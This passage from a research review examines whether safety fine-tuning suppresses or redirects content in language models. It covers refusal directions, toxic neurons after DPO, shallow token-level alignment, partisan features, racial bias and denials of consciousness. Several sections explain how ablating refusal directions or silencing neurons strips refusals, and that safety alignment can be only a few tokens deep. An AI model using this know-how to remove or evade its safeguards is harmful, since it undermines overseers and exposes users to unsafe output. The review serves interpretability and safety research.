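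Harmless requests give a better test because the model has plenty of room to refuse them more often. In Cyberey and Evans's experiments, steering toward refusal raised Llama 2 7B's refusal probability from 0.01 to 0.47 on ordinary instructions, and from 0.32 to 0.84 on the safe questions that sound dangerous. So training had pushed refusal near its maximum only on requests the model was supposed to refuse. But Llama 2 7B was still the hardest of the eight models to push toward refusing ordinary instructions, while the others reached between 0.69 and 1.00. That difference may still need explaining, since a model that starts near zero has plenty of room to refuse more.

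If preference training caused the asymmetry, the asymmetry should be much smaller in the Llama 2 base models, which Ali and colleagues didn't steer. Even if the asymmetry were confirmed, it would be weak evidence for either suppression or redirection, because either kind of training could leave a model refusing almost all harmful requests.

### What base models already contain

Arditi and colleagues tested whether fine-tuning creates the refusal direction or adapts one that pretraining had already produced. They ran harmful and harmless instructions through four base models and measured how closely each model's activations aligned with the refusal direction of its chat version. The activations aligned closely for harmful instructions but not for harmless ones, much as in the chat models. The researchers concluded that the direction exists before safety fine-tuning, which repurposes it for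 refusal.

Du, Li and colleagues (2025), in *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, reached a seemingly opposite conclusion. They computed a refusal direction separately in the base and post-trained versions of several models and found that the two directions differed. A truthfulness direction, computed in the same way from true and false statements, was very similar before and after training.

The two findings can both be right. Suppose harmful requests differ from harmless ones by (2, 2) on average in a base model, and by (2, 0) in the chat model. The cosine similarity of these directions is only about 0.7, where 1 means identical. Yet the base model's harmful requests still score 2 units higher than its harmless ones along the chat model's direction. With thousands of dimensions, the same thing can happen even when the two directions are much less alike.

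Du and colleagues also moved directions between the two models. The chat model's refusal direction worked in the base model, but the base model's had little effect in the chat model. This suggests that the base model could already refuse when given the right signal but didn't reliably produce that signal for harmful requests, and that fine-tuning changed this routing.

A study of individual neurons found similar results. Herring, Naviasky and Malhotra (2026), in *Targeted Neuron Modulation via Contrastive Pair Search*, examined eight pairs of base and instruct models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 72 billion weights. In each model they picked out the 0.1% of MLP neurons whose activity differed most between harmful and benign prompts. Switching these neurons off cut refusals of harmful requests by more than half in six of the eight instruct models. The refusal rate fell from 87%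 to 2% in Qwen2.5 7B, but only from 90% to 58% in Qwen2.5 3B.

In base models, changing the activity of the corresponding neurons mostly changed the content of the text. For example, given the prompt "How do I pick a lock?", the smallest Llama base model just repeats the question. With those neurons off, it starts explaining that lock picking is a skill people can learn, and with their activity doubled, it starts recommending a way to open a padlock. The instruct version normally refuses, but it gives a guide when the neurons are off and refuses more firmly when they are amplified. Herring and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning turns a structure that already distinguishes harmful from benign prompts into a gate for refusals.

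Their evidence is slightly weaker than that conclusion requires. They searched for neurons separately in each model, so they showed that the neurons sit in the same late layers before and after training, but not that they are the same neurons. Their examples of content shifts all come from a single prompt. The base models also refused some harmful prompts. A keyword check flagged between 2% and 35% of their answers to these prompts as refusals, with the highest rate in Qwen2.5 72B. Switching off the neurons lowered that model's rate from 35% to 21%, and the Llama 70B base model's from 12% to 3%. Some of this could be noise, since the test used only 100 prompts and a crude check. But it fits earlier work by Kissane and colleagues, cited by Du and colleagues, which found a working refusal direction in a base model. Some larger base models may already have a rudimentary gate, perhaps because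 their pretraining text included chatbots refusing things.

### More than one direction

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, dispute that each model has only one refusal direction. Instead of comparing averages, they started from a random vector and adjusted it until it had the desired effects on refusal and little effect on harmless answers. They also looked for whole sets of directions. Starting from vectors b₁ to b_N at right angles to one another, they considered every mixture

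r = λ₁b₁ + λ₂b₂ + … + λ_N b_N, with no λ below zero.

These mixtures form a cone. In models from the Gemma 2, Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3 families, the team found cones with up to five dimensions whose directions affected refusal. The weakest directions became less effective as the cone gained dimensions. In the Qwen 2.5 family, larger models supported cones with more dimensions, possibly because their activations have more entries and so more room for separate directions.

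Wollschläger and colleagues found that ablating one direction could weaken another at right angles to it further along in the network, because later layers mix the two. They then set a stricter condition, under which ablating either direction must not change how strongly the other is present at any layer, and found several directions that came close to meeting it. In Gemma 2 2B, ablating more of these directions together stopped more refusals, and ablating four or more worked better than ablating the ordinary difference-in-means direction. They conclude that refusal has several independent mechanisms.

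One mechanism with several inputs can produce the same pattern. Imagine a model that refuses whenever the two numbers in its activation add up to more than 5. Harmful requests give (3, 3) and harmless ones give (1, 1). Ablating either number reduces the harmful total to 3 and stops the refusal. Adding 4 to either number raises the harmless total to 6 and causes a refusal. An experimenter would find two directions at right angles, each of which controls refusal without affecting the other, although the model applies a single rule. The researchers also point out that they optimised all their directions on the same target answers, which may have kept them from finding fully distinct mechanisms.

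For the suppression view, the number of directions matters less than what they do, because several directions together can still block content. But the cones do undermine the inference from "removing this direction stops refusals" to "this direction is the refusal mechanism", since removing other directions would also have stopped refusals.

### Safety in the weights

A more serious objection is that safety may not be a separate part of the model. In *Safety Subspaces Are Not Linearly Distinct*, Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025) subtracted a base model's weights from those of its aligned version to find the main directions in which alignment had changed them. Then they trained the aligned model further, on either mathematics problems or harmful answers, and kept only the part of each update that lay along those directions.

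The directions mattered for both the harmful training and the mathematics, whereas directions specific to safety should have mattered more for the harmful training. In five Llama and Qwen models with at most 7 billion weights, updates along these directions improved mathematics more than updates along random ones did, and made harmful training more harmful. The team also ran the opposite experiment, training models on data that was one-fifth harmful and removing the part of the update along the alignment directions. This reduced both harmfulness and mathematical ability. They report that harmful and helpful prompts produce activations in overlapping regions.

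These findings don't contradict the ablation results. Two sets of activations can overlap and still have different averages, and removing that difference can change what the model does even if no boundary cleanly separates the sets. A direction in activations is also different from a direction in weights. But the study is evidence against the idea that safety fine-tuning adds a filter to an otherwise unchanged model, because at least in small models, the weight changes most associated with alignment run along directions that matter for learning in general.

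### Recognising harm without refusing

The refusal direction comes from comparing harmful with harmless requests, so it might represent harm, refusal or a mixture of the two. In *Knowing without Acting*, Wu, Xie and colleagues (2026) tried to separate them in Llama 3.1 8B, Mistral 7B and Qwen2.5 7B. They compared normal runs with runs where they had disabled parts of the network involved in refusing. Any difference between harmful and benign prompts that remained with those parts disabled should reflect only recognition of harm. The resulting recognition and refusal directions were nearly opposite in early layers, with a similarity of about −0.9. In deep layers they were about as unrelated as random vectors.

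Removing the refusal direction stopped the models from refusing but left their recognition of harm in place. To test the reverse, the team steered the models toward reading 100 ambiguous prompts as malicious. Llama read 42% of the prompts that way but refused only about a tenth of those, and it answered the rest with harmful content and a warning. Mistral read 74% as malicious and refused 93% of those, while Qwen read 96% as malicious and refused 94% of those.

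Wu and colleagues say that changing a model's recognition of harm alters how it understands a prompt without triggering a refusal. Their figures support this for Llama, but in Mistral and Qwen, inducing recognition of harm was nearly always enough to cause a refusal. The directions for recognition and refusal may therefore be geometrically separate while the first still influences the second.

The refusal directions corresponded to different words in each model. Llama's corresponded to legal terms, Mistral's to cautions such as "warning", and Qwen's mostly to fragments of code. These differences are some of the better evidence that safety fine-tuning doesn't produce the same mechanism in every model. With only three models, it isn't clear whether the architecture, the pretraining or the safety data caused them.

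The order of training can also affect how broadly a model suppresses its answers. *A Unified Mechanistic Analysis of Knowledge- and Safety-Based Refusals* (2026) describes training models to refuse both unsafe requests and questions they couldn't answer reliably. When safety training came first, the suppression was broad: the models refused unsafe requests at high rates but lost much of their general ability and gave fewer correct answers. In the opposite order, they learned both kinds of refusal, applied them fairly precisely, and kept their abilities.

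### Whether the direction affects other answers

Almost all of these experiments count refusals, so they show little about the substantive answers that separate suppression from redirection. TruthfulQA, a test that includes questions based on popular misconceptions, provides some evidence about those answers. All 13 models scored between 1.0 and 5.9 points lower on it after Arditi and colleagues removed the refusal direction. When asked why the government lies about UFOs being alien ships, the original Llama 3 8B disputed the premise, while the modified model suggested reasons for a cover-up. Neither answer is a refusal, so the direction also influenced which substantive answer the model gave.

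Some of that influence came from the way the team found the direction. The directions that Wollschläger and colleagues optimised reduced the drop in TruthfulQA scores by 40% on average compared with difference-in-means. But a drop remained in all seven models tested, so either these directions still pick up something besides refusal, or the mechanism that makes a model refuse also makes it more likely to correct a false premise. Anyone who uses the refusal direction to study other behaviour, such as how models describe themselves, has to allow for this.

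Suppression remains a good description of what happens with plainly harmful requests. The model can still produce the content, and a small set of directions determines whether it does. It is much harder to defend the claim that a single direction does this in every model, or that the mechanism is the same everywhere. Removing refusal from a chat model also doesn't turn it back into its base model. The experiments compare the chat model with an altered version of itself, so they don't show how much training had already redirected its other behaviour.

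## Toxic and partisan content: what remains inside the model after training

Toxic language and partisan opinion are more informative than refusals, which leave little text to compare with what the model would otherwise have written. Training usually changes the wording or stance of a toxic or partisan answer instead of replacing it with a refusal. Researchers can also use both kinds of content to check whether what has disappeared from a model's output is still in its weights and activations.

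### Toxic vectors after DPO

Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, examined what DPO does inside a model when it reduces toxicity. They worked with two base models, GPT-2 medium and Llama 2 7B. In GPT-2, the output of an MLP layer is a sum with one term for each neuron:

MLP(x) = m₁v₁ + m₂v₂ + …, with mᵢ = f(kᵢ · x).

Neuron i adds the vector vᵢ to the residual stream, and kᵢ determines which activations trigger the neuron. The function f stays near zero for negative inputs and grows with positive ones. If vᵢ points toward curse words, the model becomes more likely to write them whenever x triggers that neuron.

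To find such neurons, the team trained a linear probe on about 560,000 toxic and non-toxic online comments and picked the 128 vectors most similar to the probe's direction. Many of these vectors promoted curses and insults. On 1,199 prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, GPT-2 had an average toxicity score of 0.453, and subtracting a single toxic vector from the residual stream lowered it to 0.305.

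The researchers then trained both models with DPO on pairs of continuations of Wikipedia sentences. The preferred continuation was GPT-2's ordinary output, and the rejected one was a version pushed toward toxicity. GPT-2's score fell to 0.208, and Llama 2's fell from 0.359 to 0.138. The weights hardly changed, and every set of them, including the toxic vectors, had a cosine similarity above 0.99 with its values before training.

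In GPT-2, training shifted the residual stream so that it seldom activated the toxic neurons. Suppose a toxic neuron has k = (1, 0) and a prompt gives x = (2, 1). Their dot product is 2, so the neuron fires. If earlier layers add an offset of (−2.5, 0), x becomes (−0.5, 1), the product falls to −0.5, and the neuron barely activates, even though k and v are unchanged. The actual offset in GPT-2 came from tiny changes to a great many neurons in earlier layers. In Llama 2, each neuron has an extra gate, and DPO mostly closed the gates of the toxic neurons.

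Lee and colleagues made a handful of toxic neurons easier to trigger in the trained models. GPT-2's toxicity rose to 0.458, slightly above its level before training. Llama 2's rose only to 0.244, reversing about half of the reduction from training. DPO had therefore not erased either model's capacity to produce toxic text.

This is close to pure suppression, partly because the team used the model's own ordinary text as the preferred answers in the training data, so DPO taught it little except to avoid toxicity. The odds between harmless words still moved a little. For the prompt "So I'm starting to think she's full of", "surprises" entered GPT-2's five most likely next words after DPO, and "something" dropped out. Suppression could cause this shift without any redirection, because blocking whole answers can also change the odds between harmless words. Such a block multiplies the probability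 of each next word by the chance that the rest of the answer will be acceptable, so a harmless word that often leads to toxic text becomes less likely relative to other harmless words.

### How much the toxic neurons explain

Reactivating toxic neurons can bring toxicity back even if quieting them was only a small part of what training did. In *How Does DPO Reduce Toxicity?*, a follow-up co-authored by Lee, Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024) directly measured how much quieting these neurons contributed. In models that had not yet gone through DPO, they set only the toxic neurons to their post-DPO activations, then did the same with a much larger set of neurons.

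| Model | Toxicity before DPO | With 256 toxic neurons set to their post-DPO values | With four large groups of neurons set to theirs | After DPO | Share of DPO's effect from the toxic neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.139 | 0.210 | 24% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.278 | 0.241 | 3% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.260 | 0.245 | 2.5% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.138 | 0.191 | 16.5% |

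The toxic neurons account for at most a quarter of the reduction. DPO shifted nearly every neuron slightly, and between 52% and 58% of them ended up writing less along the toxicity direction, while the others wrote more. Yang and colleagues sorted the neurons that wrote less into four groups. Those pointing toward toxicity became less active, and those pointing away from it became more active. Together, the four groups match or beat DPO in two models and come close in the other two. The comparison favors them because they exclude all the neurons that DPO caused to write more along the toxicity direction.

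Yang and colleagues describe part of this as the promotion of "anti-toxicity", a term that suggests more redirection toward something positive than their evidence shows. They define the anti-toxic neurons only as those pointing away from the probe's direction, and when they reversed some of these neurons' vectors, the nearest words were curses. Making such a neuron more active does much the same as making a toxic neuron less active, because both push the residual stream the same way along one axis.

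The follow-up supports the earlier paper's main finding, since the toxic vectors again survived training almost unchanged. But it corrects the view that DPO works by switching off a few toxic neurons. Its analysis depends on treating toxicity as a single direction. When the team tried three directions in GPT-2, the same neuron could be toxic along one and anti-toxic along another, so the neurons no longer fit into the four groups.

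DPO is only one training method. In *Mechanistic Analysis of Alignment Algorithms in Language Models*, Sinha, Garg and colleagues (2026) trained three small instruct models with six preference methods and tested how well a linear probe could tell preferred answers from rejected ones. DPO made the two harder to separate in the Llama and Qwen models, PPO left them about as separable as before, and two other methods made them easier to separate. The results also varied between model families. The training data covered general preferences and did not focus on toxicity, but the results suggest that DPO's effects on one model may not hold for safety training as a whole.

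Researchers who want to erase toxic features from a model have to train for it explicitly. *Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) starts from the premise that DPO makes toxic text less likely without removing the features behind it. Its method uses the same kind of pairs as DPO but also penalises the model if a classifier can tell toxic from benign continuations by their activations.

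### The first few tokens

In *Safety Alignment Should be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, first released in 2024, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2025) looked for the effect of safety training along the length of the answer instead of inside the network. They found that safety training can work mainly by changing the model's probabilities over the first few tokens. In both Llama 2 and Gemma, the base and aligned versions continue an answer in much the same way once it has begun.

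*When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) explains why training would produce this pattern. A base model that has already written the start of a refusal will usually finish it, so training changes little after the opening. In supervised fine-tuning, the size of the gradient on a correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. If a base model gives the first word of a refusal a probability of 0.01 and a later word 0.9, the gradient is about ten times as large for the first word (0.99 versus 0.1).

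The finding applies to particular training recipes, and newer ones affect more of the response. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared standard DPO with training in stages on three models. Staged training lowered the probability of unsafe text about three times as much in total. Between the 20th and the 100th token, the paper's measure of suppression was 3.3 for standard DPO and 9.0 for staged training, so standard DPO had some effect there too. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety before answering, reports a large difference from the base model throughout responses to safety prompts and a small one on general prompts.

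Even if fine-tuning changes only the early tokens, a model can still track what it is writing later in the response. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) inserted the marker that normally opens an assistant's turn partway through a response and read the activations at that point. In models from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma, DeepSeek and other families, the activations at the marker for harmful and harmless responses became easier to separate as the text went on. At the last ordinary token, the activations for the two kinds of response still overlapped. The network contained information that a response had become harmful, but the model didn't reliably act on it.

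*Rethinking Deep Alignment Through The Lens Of Incomplete Learning* (2025) examined the tokens that a base model favours more than its aligned version does. Most were punctuation, formatting or structural tokens, and few were openly harmful words. The paper concludes that safety training changes style and structure across the whole vocabulary. This finding supports redirection over suppression, but suppressing whole answers could also make some of these tokens less likely, such as a list number that often opens a set of harmful instructions.

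### Partisan scores before and after training

Substantive answers are easier to study on political topics, because a chat model can discuss abortion or health care at length without refusing. In *The Neutral Mask*, Tam (2026) compared Llama 3.1 8B with its instruct version. She attributes the differences to RLHF, which is correct only in the broad sense of the term.

In earlier work, Tam found a partisan direction in the instruct model by training a linear probe on 190,491 tweets by members of Congress. The probe used activations from layer 18 of the model's 32 layers. A text's score is the dot product of its activation and the probe's direction. Republican tweets averaged 0.080 and Democratic tweets averaged −0.086.

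For the new study, she gave both models 84 sentence openings, such as "Abortion access in America should be", along with some on history, science and cooking. The base model usually picked a side, writing that abortion access should be "a right, not a privilege", and that Medicare for All would be a disaster for the American people. It completed "The Heritage Foundation promotes" in the conservative think tank's own voice. The instruct model called abortion a complex and sensitive topic and set out arguments, and it described the Heritage Foundation as an outside observer would.

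The scores changed along with the text:

| | Base model | Instruct model |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.101 | 0.169 |
| Standard deviation | 0.235 | 0.07 |
| Lowest score | −0.5 | −0.011 |
| Highest score | 1.253 | 0.388 |

The spread shrank to less than a third while the mean rose, which fits neither ablation nor a pure translation but looks like a contraction toward a point c by a factor k. Tam doesn't fit one, but her summary figures are enough for a rough calculation:

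k = 0.07 / 0.235 ≈ 0.30

c = (0.169 − 0.30 × 0.101) / (1 − 0.30) ≈ 0.20

A contraction with these values would move the base model's lowest score from −0.5 to −0.01, almost exactly the instruct model's lowest. But it would move the highest from 1.253 to about 0.52, well above the instruct model's actual highest of 0.388. A single contraction factor therefore doesn't describe the whole range. The Heritage Foundation prompt, which has the base model's highest score, also accounts for more than a quarter of that model's variance. Without that prompt, k would be about 0.35.

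Whenever the spread of scores falls, some k and c will fit the two sets, so the match at the lower end is weak support for contraction. A better test would compare the models prompt by prompt. If the instruct model's scores rise and fall with the base model's, training has pulled each prompt's score toward a centre and kept the prompts in order. If the two sets are unrelated, the instruct model simply has a narrower range, and the base model's scores have not contracted in the strict sense. The slope of a line fitted to the 84 pairs would be 0.30 times their correlation, so it could be at most 0.30 and might be zero or negative.

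A more basic problem is that Tam trained the probe only on the instruct model. The same direction may pick up non-partisan variation in the base model, which would widen the spread of that model's scores. Tam therefore warns against reading the base model's scores as partisan, although its text did tend to follow them. A second probe, trained on the base model, would show whether the spread also falls along that model's own partisan direction.

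Formatting may also have contributed. The instruct model often restarted the sentence instead of continuing it, as chat models do when they treat a text as a user's message. If the prompts used the chat template, they all had the same markers around them, which alone could have made their activations more alike.

### What the centre represents

The centre of about 0.20 is on the Republican side of zero and further from zero than the average Republican tweet, yet Tam found the instruct model's answers balanced. To see what made up the positive scores, she trained a sparse autoencoder on the congressional tweets and split the instruct model's mean score of 0.169 into three parts. A constant built into the autoencoder contributed 0.114 (68%), active features contributed 0.041, and reconstruction error accounted for the rest.

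The constant reflects the average position of congressional tweets and is the same for every prompt and both models, so it can't explain why the instruct model's mean is higher than the base model's. Most of the feature contribution came from one feature that is active on formal, structured tweets with numbered points and cited statistics. Republicans wrote 18 of the 20 tweets that Tam lists as activating it most. She concludes that training taught the model a formal style, which scores as slightly Republican because the politicians who tweeted that way were mostly Republicans.

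Tam also picked out five features that responded to recognisable political messages, such as attacks on Biden or advocacy of progressive laws. In the base model, they were active on a few prompts. One that responded to social justice messages was active on prompts about abortion and Planned Parenthood, but also on prompts about healthy breakfasts and car buying. In the instruct model, all five were inactive on all 84 prompts. The number of different features active across the prompts fell from 706 in the base model to 244 in the instruct model, and on a given prompt only 28.3% of the active features were the same in both.

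Tam stresses that the five features were zero, not just weaker. However, her autoencoder keeps only the 64 most active features for each input and sets the rest to zero, so a political feature that training had only weakened would also read as exactly zero once it dropped out of the top 64. The autoencoder also learned its dictionary from tweets, so it may poorly describe the activations of a chat model preparing a numbered list. The low overlap shows that the same prompts produce quite different activations in the two models at that layer, but it can't establish that political content is absent from the instruct model.

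### Steering single political features

Tam then added individual features to both models while they wrote. She tested two political features, three style features and the whole partisan direction as a control on 12 prompts, producing 360 outputs per model. When she added the anti-Biden feature, the base model called the federal government's diversity programmes "a joke". When she added the progressive feature, it called them a moral imperative. The instruct model gave an institutional description both times, with only slightly different framing. Neither feature changed either model's advice on cooking a steak.

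Tam infers that training severed the causal path from partisan representations to text. The differences between the two models' text are evidence for this, though she gives them as examples and doesn't count how often each model changed sides. She also notes that steering moved the partisan score by the same amount in both models, but this adds no evidence, because adding a vector changes a dot product by a fixed amount whatever the model does with it.

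"Severed" is also too strong. In Tam's earlier study, amplifying the whole partisan direction reversed the instruct model's stance, so its text still depends on that direction. The model may need a larger push, or a push along many features at once, before its answer changes. Either would fit a change in routing, in which later layers respond less to a political signal they can still use.

The study partly supports both suppression and redirection. The instruct model retains partisan structure but seldom writes in a partisan voice, which favours suppression. But if training had only blocked partisan answers, the base model's other continuations would have kept their old proportions. Instead, the instruct model wrote in a way the base model rarely did. It hedged, listed perspectives and used headings, much like the Llama 2 chat model that shifted toward "both" on controversial questions. The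 style also changed on the steak prompt, which Tam uses as a control because the two models gave similar advice. The base model simply said to sear the meat and finish it in the oven, while the instruct model called it a matter of personal preference and began a numbered list of methods. There was no partisan content to suppress, so this change must be redirection.

The balance also depends on the question format. Other studies have found that chat models lean left when they must agree or disagree with political statements. Tam suggests that such tests rule out a balanced answer and so reveal a default that open questions hide. All her results come from one pair of models. A company that wanted a chat model with a distinct political voice would presumably train it toward a different centre.

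### Concepts that persist under an instruction

Content can remain inside a model after an ordinary instruction not to mention it, as well as after safety training. In *The Attentional White Bear Effect in Transformer Language Models*, Ramnauth and Scassellati (2026) told models not to mention something and looked for it in the models' activations. The title refers to a psychology experiment in which people who tried not to think of a white bear kept thinking of one.

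The researchers used 17 concepts, from white bears to violence and fraud, and 136 writing tasks, such as describing an arctic environment. In different versions of each task, they told Llama 3.1 8B to include the concept, told it to avoid the concept, or didn't mention the concept. The answers never named a forbidden concept, but a linear probe still detected it inside the model, far more strongly than when the prompt hadn't mentioned it, though less strongly than when the prompt had asked for it. Mistral 7B and Gemma 7B showed the same ordering across the three versions.

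Part of this is unsurprising, since a prompt that says "do not mention white bear" contains the words "white bear", and the main measurements averaged over all tokens. Ramnauth and Scassellati therefore also used descriptions in place of the name, such as "a large white mammal living in arctic regions". The concept was still readable, but a description is also meant to evoke it. When measured only at the last token, the effect of a direct ban was strongest in early layers and faded in later ones.

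Answers written under a ban were also slightly closer in meaning to the banned concept than answers to prompts that never mentioned it, by 0.012 on a similarity scale. When told not to mention self-harm, the models often wrote about crisis management and safety planning, which suggests that even a plain prohibition can redirect what a model writes.

Nobody trained these models to avoid white bears, and the study didn't intervene on the activations. But a model may need to represent a topic to avoid it. If so, finding the topic in a safety-trained model's activations is evidence that training didn't erase it, but does little to show whether training suppressed or redirected the answers.

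### A concept that fades

In one case, training seems to have weakened a concept internally, and the answers became more biased. *Aligned but Blind* (Sun, Mao and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama 3 for racial stereotypes with 9,232 explicit and implicit prompts. Explicit prompts asked whether the model agreed that "black" goes with an object such as a revolver. Implicit prompts asked it to pair "black" and "white" with words such as "revolver" and "wallet", without specifying whether "black" and "white" meant race or colour.

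In the 70-billion-parameter model, the share of biased answers to explicit prompts fell from 49.6% in the base version to 8.1% in the aligned one. On implicit prompts, it rose from 64.1% to 91.4%, compared with 50% expected by chance. Replacing "black" and "white" with names that suggest race lowered the aligned model's figure to 38.5%.

Sun and colleagues suspected that the aligned model was treating "black" and "white" as colours, which did not trigger its safeguards. Using the smaller 8-billion-weight models, they tested this by copying the activations for the two words from the implicit prompts into a question asking whether a hidden word referred to race or colour. Positive scores mean colour and negative scores mean race. The aligned model scored 0.188, almost the same as for prompts plainly about colour, and −0.345 for the names. The base model scored −0.022, which the researchers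 take to mean that it represented both senses equally.

The base model's score is hard to interpret, however. The model also scored −0.022 on the prompts about colour and −0.038 on the names, so this test barely separated race from colour in the base model. A base model that answers such questions poorly would score near zero whatever its internal representations. The claim that training reduced awareness of race is therefore less well supported than the finding that the aligned model interprets the ambiguous words as colours. The rise in implicit bias is uncertain for a similar reason, because a base model that follows the pairing task unreliably would produce a result closer to 50%.

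The steering experiment does not rely on a comparison with the base model. Sun and colleagues took the activations for "black" and "white" from a text that was explicitly about race and inserted them into the aligned 8-billion-parameter model as it processed implicit prompts. Biased answers fell from 97.3% to 71.2%. Replacing activations in early layers reduced bias most, while replacing them in late layers had little or no effect. Further training that taught the model to read the words as racial lowered the figure to 42.4% and also reduced biased answers to explicit prompts.

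The aligned model still had a concept of race, since names evoked it. But whether it avoided a stereotype depended on how its early layers represented the question. A filter that only blocked forbidden words in the output would have missed an answer that paired "black" with "revolver", because neither word is forbidden.

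## Denials of consciousness and feelings: one behaviour, different results across models

When someone asks a chat model whether it has feelings, the usual answer is that, as an AI, it has none. *Consciousness with the Serial Numbers Filed Off* (2026) measures such denials in 115 commercial models and attributes them to a quiet consensus among the major AI companies that language models should deny being conscious. The answer varies little between models, so if safety fine-tuning works in much the same way in all of them, researchers should find similar mechanisms behind it.

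Denials also suit the test for redirection better than refusals do. "I have no feelings" is a substantive answer, so a shift toward it counts as redirection even when refusals are excluded. The experiments don't settle whether any of these models is conscious. They examine what makes a model affirm or deny experience, which could be the same whether the answer is true or false.

### Where the denials come from

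In *Who Put the I in AI?*, Šekrst (2026) looked for the origin of these statements in Pythia and OLMo 2, two model families whose developers published intermediate stages of training. The standard denial was almost absent from the pretraining text but common in the far smaller set of example dialogues used for fine-tuning. In OLMo 2, supervised fine-tuning made the model speak of itself as an AI by default, which looks like redirection, and preference training then suppressed the remaining claims of experience. The models had at most 1.4 billion parameters, and larger ones may have learned their denials differently.

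*As a Language Model* (Maczan, 2026) compared eight base models with their instruct versions, using ten prompts such as "What does it feel like to be you?" The instruct models answered both with and without the chat template. Another language model judged whether each answer denied or claimed an inner life.

| | Denies feelings or other inner capacities | Claims feelings or experience | Denials per claim |
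|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 12% | 5.5% | 2.2 |
| Instruct model without the template | 36% | 15% | 2.4 |
| Instruct model with the template | 53% | 1% | 53 |

If training had only blocked claims of experience, denials would have risen from 12% to at most 12 / 0.945, or about 12.7%. They rose to 53%, so training must have redirected the models toward denial.

In the middle row, however, where the fine-tuned models run without the template, both kinds of answer are about three times as common as in the base models, and their ratio is almost the same. In that format, fine-tuning seems mostly to have made the models talk about themselves more. The strong preference for denial appears only with the template. The template's effect still depends on training, because a model has to learn what the template's markers mean. But comparing a base model without a template to an instruct model with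 one measures the effects of the format and the weights together.

Maczan also found a difference-in-means direction for denials in three of the instruct models. Adding it to a model running without the template raised denials to at least the level the template produces. Denials and claims of experience behaved largely independently. Their directions were only weakly related, with cosine similarities between 0.17 and 0.44, and steering a model away from denial mostly left its claims of experience unchanged.

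### Removing the refusal direction

The largest reported changes in self-description come from Kim, Street and colleagues (2026), a group mostly at Google. In their July paper, *Inducing language models to assert their own consciousness restores human beliefs and values*, they argue that safety fine-tuning suppresses a model's tendency to attribute minds to itself and, as a side effect, to animals and objects. They tested the instruct versions of Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 2B and Gemma 2 9B with a questionnaire that psychologists use to measure how readily people attribute minds to things. Respondents rate, for example, to what extent a cheetah experiences emotions or a car has free will, on a scale from 0 to 10. The team added questions about chatbots, humans and the model itself.

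They asked the questions under three conditions. The first used the ordinary instruct model. In the second they ablated the refusal direction. In the third they added a "consciousness vector", the difference-in-means direction between texts in which a model affirms being conscious and texts in which it denies it. These are the averages over the three models, with the answers of 500 Americans for comparison:

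| Mind attributed to | Instruct model | Refusal direction removed | Consciousness vector added | Human average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The model itself | 2.17 | 4.77 | 7.04 | not asked |
| Chatbots | 2.41 | 4.39 | 6.95 | 2.57 |
| Technology | 1.88 | 3.66 | 6.82 | 1.86 |
| Oceans, trees and other natural things | 2.26 | 4.33 | 6.99 | 2.36 |
| Animals | 4.04 | 5.59 | 7.54 | 6.25 |
| Humans | 7.00 | 7.57 | 7.11 | not asked |

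The researchers chose the strength of the consciousness vector partly by how much it raised the models' ratings of themselves, so the rise to 7.04 isn't an independent finding. The spread to other entities is more informative. So is the effect of removing the refusal direction, because the researchers didn't select that direction for its effect on self-description.

The results differed widely between models. Asked whether it was conscious, Llama rated itself 5.34 before any intervention, so it hardly denied being conscious on this scale. Removing the refusal direction raised its rating to 6.29. With the same procedure, Gemma 2 2B rose from 1.88 to 7.56, but Gemma 2 9B rose only from 0.00 to 0.15. The pooled effect on this question therefore comes mainly from one small model. Kim and colleagues emphasise that all three models moved in the same direction, but the two Gemma models responded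 very differently despite coming from the same developer and generation.

In the July paper, ablation did not significantly change ratings of humans. An earlier version from March, *Theory of Mind and Self-Attributions of Mentality are Dissociable in LLMs* (Kim, Street and colleagues, 2026), used the same three models and found a borderline rise of 0.74 points (p = 0.050). In both papers the ratings of humans began near 7, which left less room to rise than a rating near 2 would, so the evidence that humans are an exception is weaker than the July result alone suggests.

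The March paper also claims that the suppression of mind attribution is an unintended result of training against malicious use. Its evidence is that 89% of the 260 harmful requests used to locate the refusal direction concern malicious use, while almost none treat the AI as human-like. But the researchers assembled those requests themselves. Meta and Google trained their models on different data, which may well have included denials of consciousness, as OLMo 2's training data did. The ablation shows that the refusal direction influences how a model describes itself, but not which training examples created the link.

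### Whether anything is restored

The word "restores" in the July paper's title fits only the ratings of animals, if it means a return to human levels. The unmodified models rated animals more than two points below the human average, and ablation closed most of that gap. For technology, the unmodified models were already within 0.02 points of the human average. Ablation raised their ratings to almost twice that average, and steering raised them to more than three times. Ratings of chatbots and natural things moved away from the human average in the same way.

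The word could also mean a return to what the models were like before safety fine-tuning. Kim and colleagues didn't give the questionnaire to any base models, so they can't show such a return. The base models in Maczan's study claimed experience in only 5.5% of answers, although free-text answers and ratings out of 10 aren't directly comparable.

Better evidence for a return to human levels comes from 95 questions that the team took from the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes. On whether there is life after death, people lean toward yes. The unmodified models leaned strongly toward no, but the steered models switched to yes. Across all the questions, both interventions brought the models' answers closer to people's, as measured by KL divergence. This divergence can also fall when a model becomes less certain without changing its answer. If people split evenly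 between two options and a model gives one of them 99%, the divergence is about 1.6. If the model lowers that to 80%, the divergence falls to about 0.2, though the model still favours the same option. The overall improvement may therefore combine real changes of answer, such as the one on life after death, with a general loss of certainty.

### A general tendency to agree

On every question about minds, a higher number attributes more mind. An intervention that made models agree with whatever they read, or pick higher numbers, would therefore raise the scores without changing anything specific to minds.

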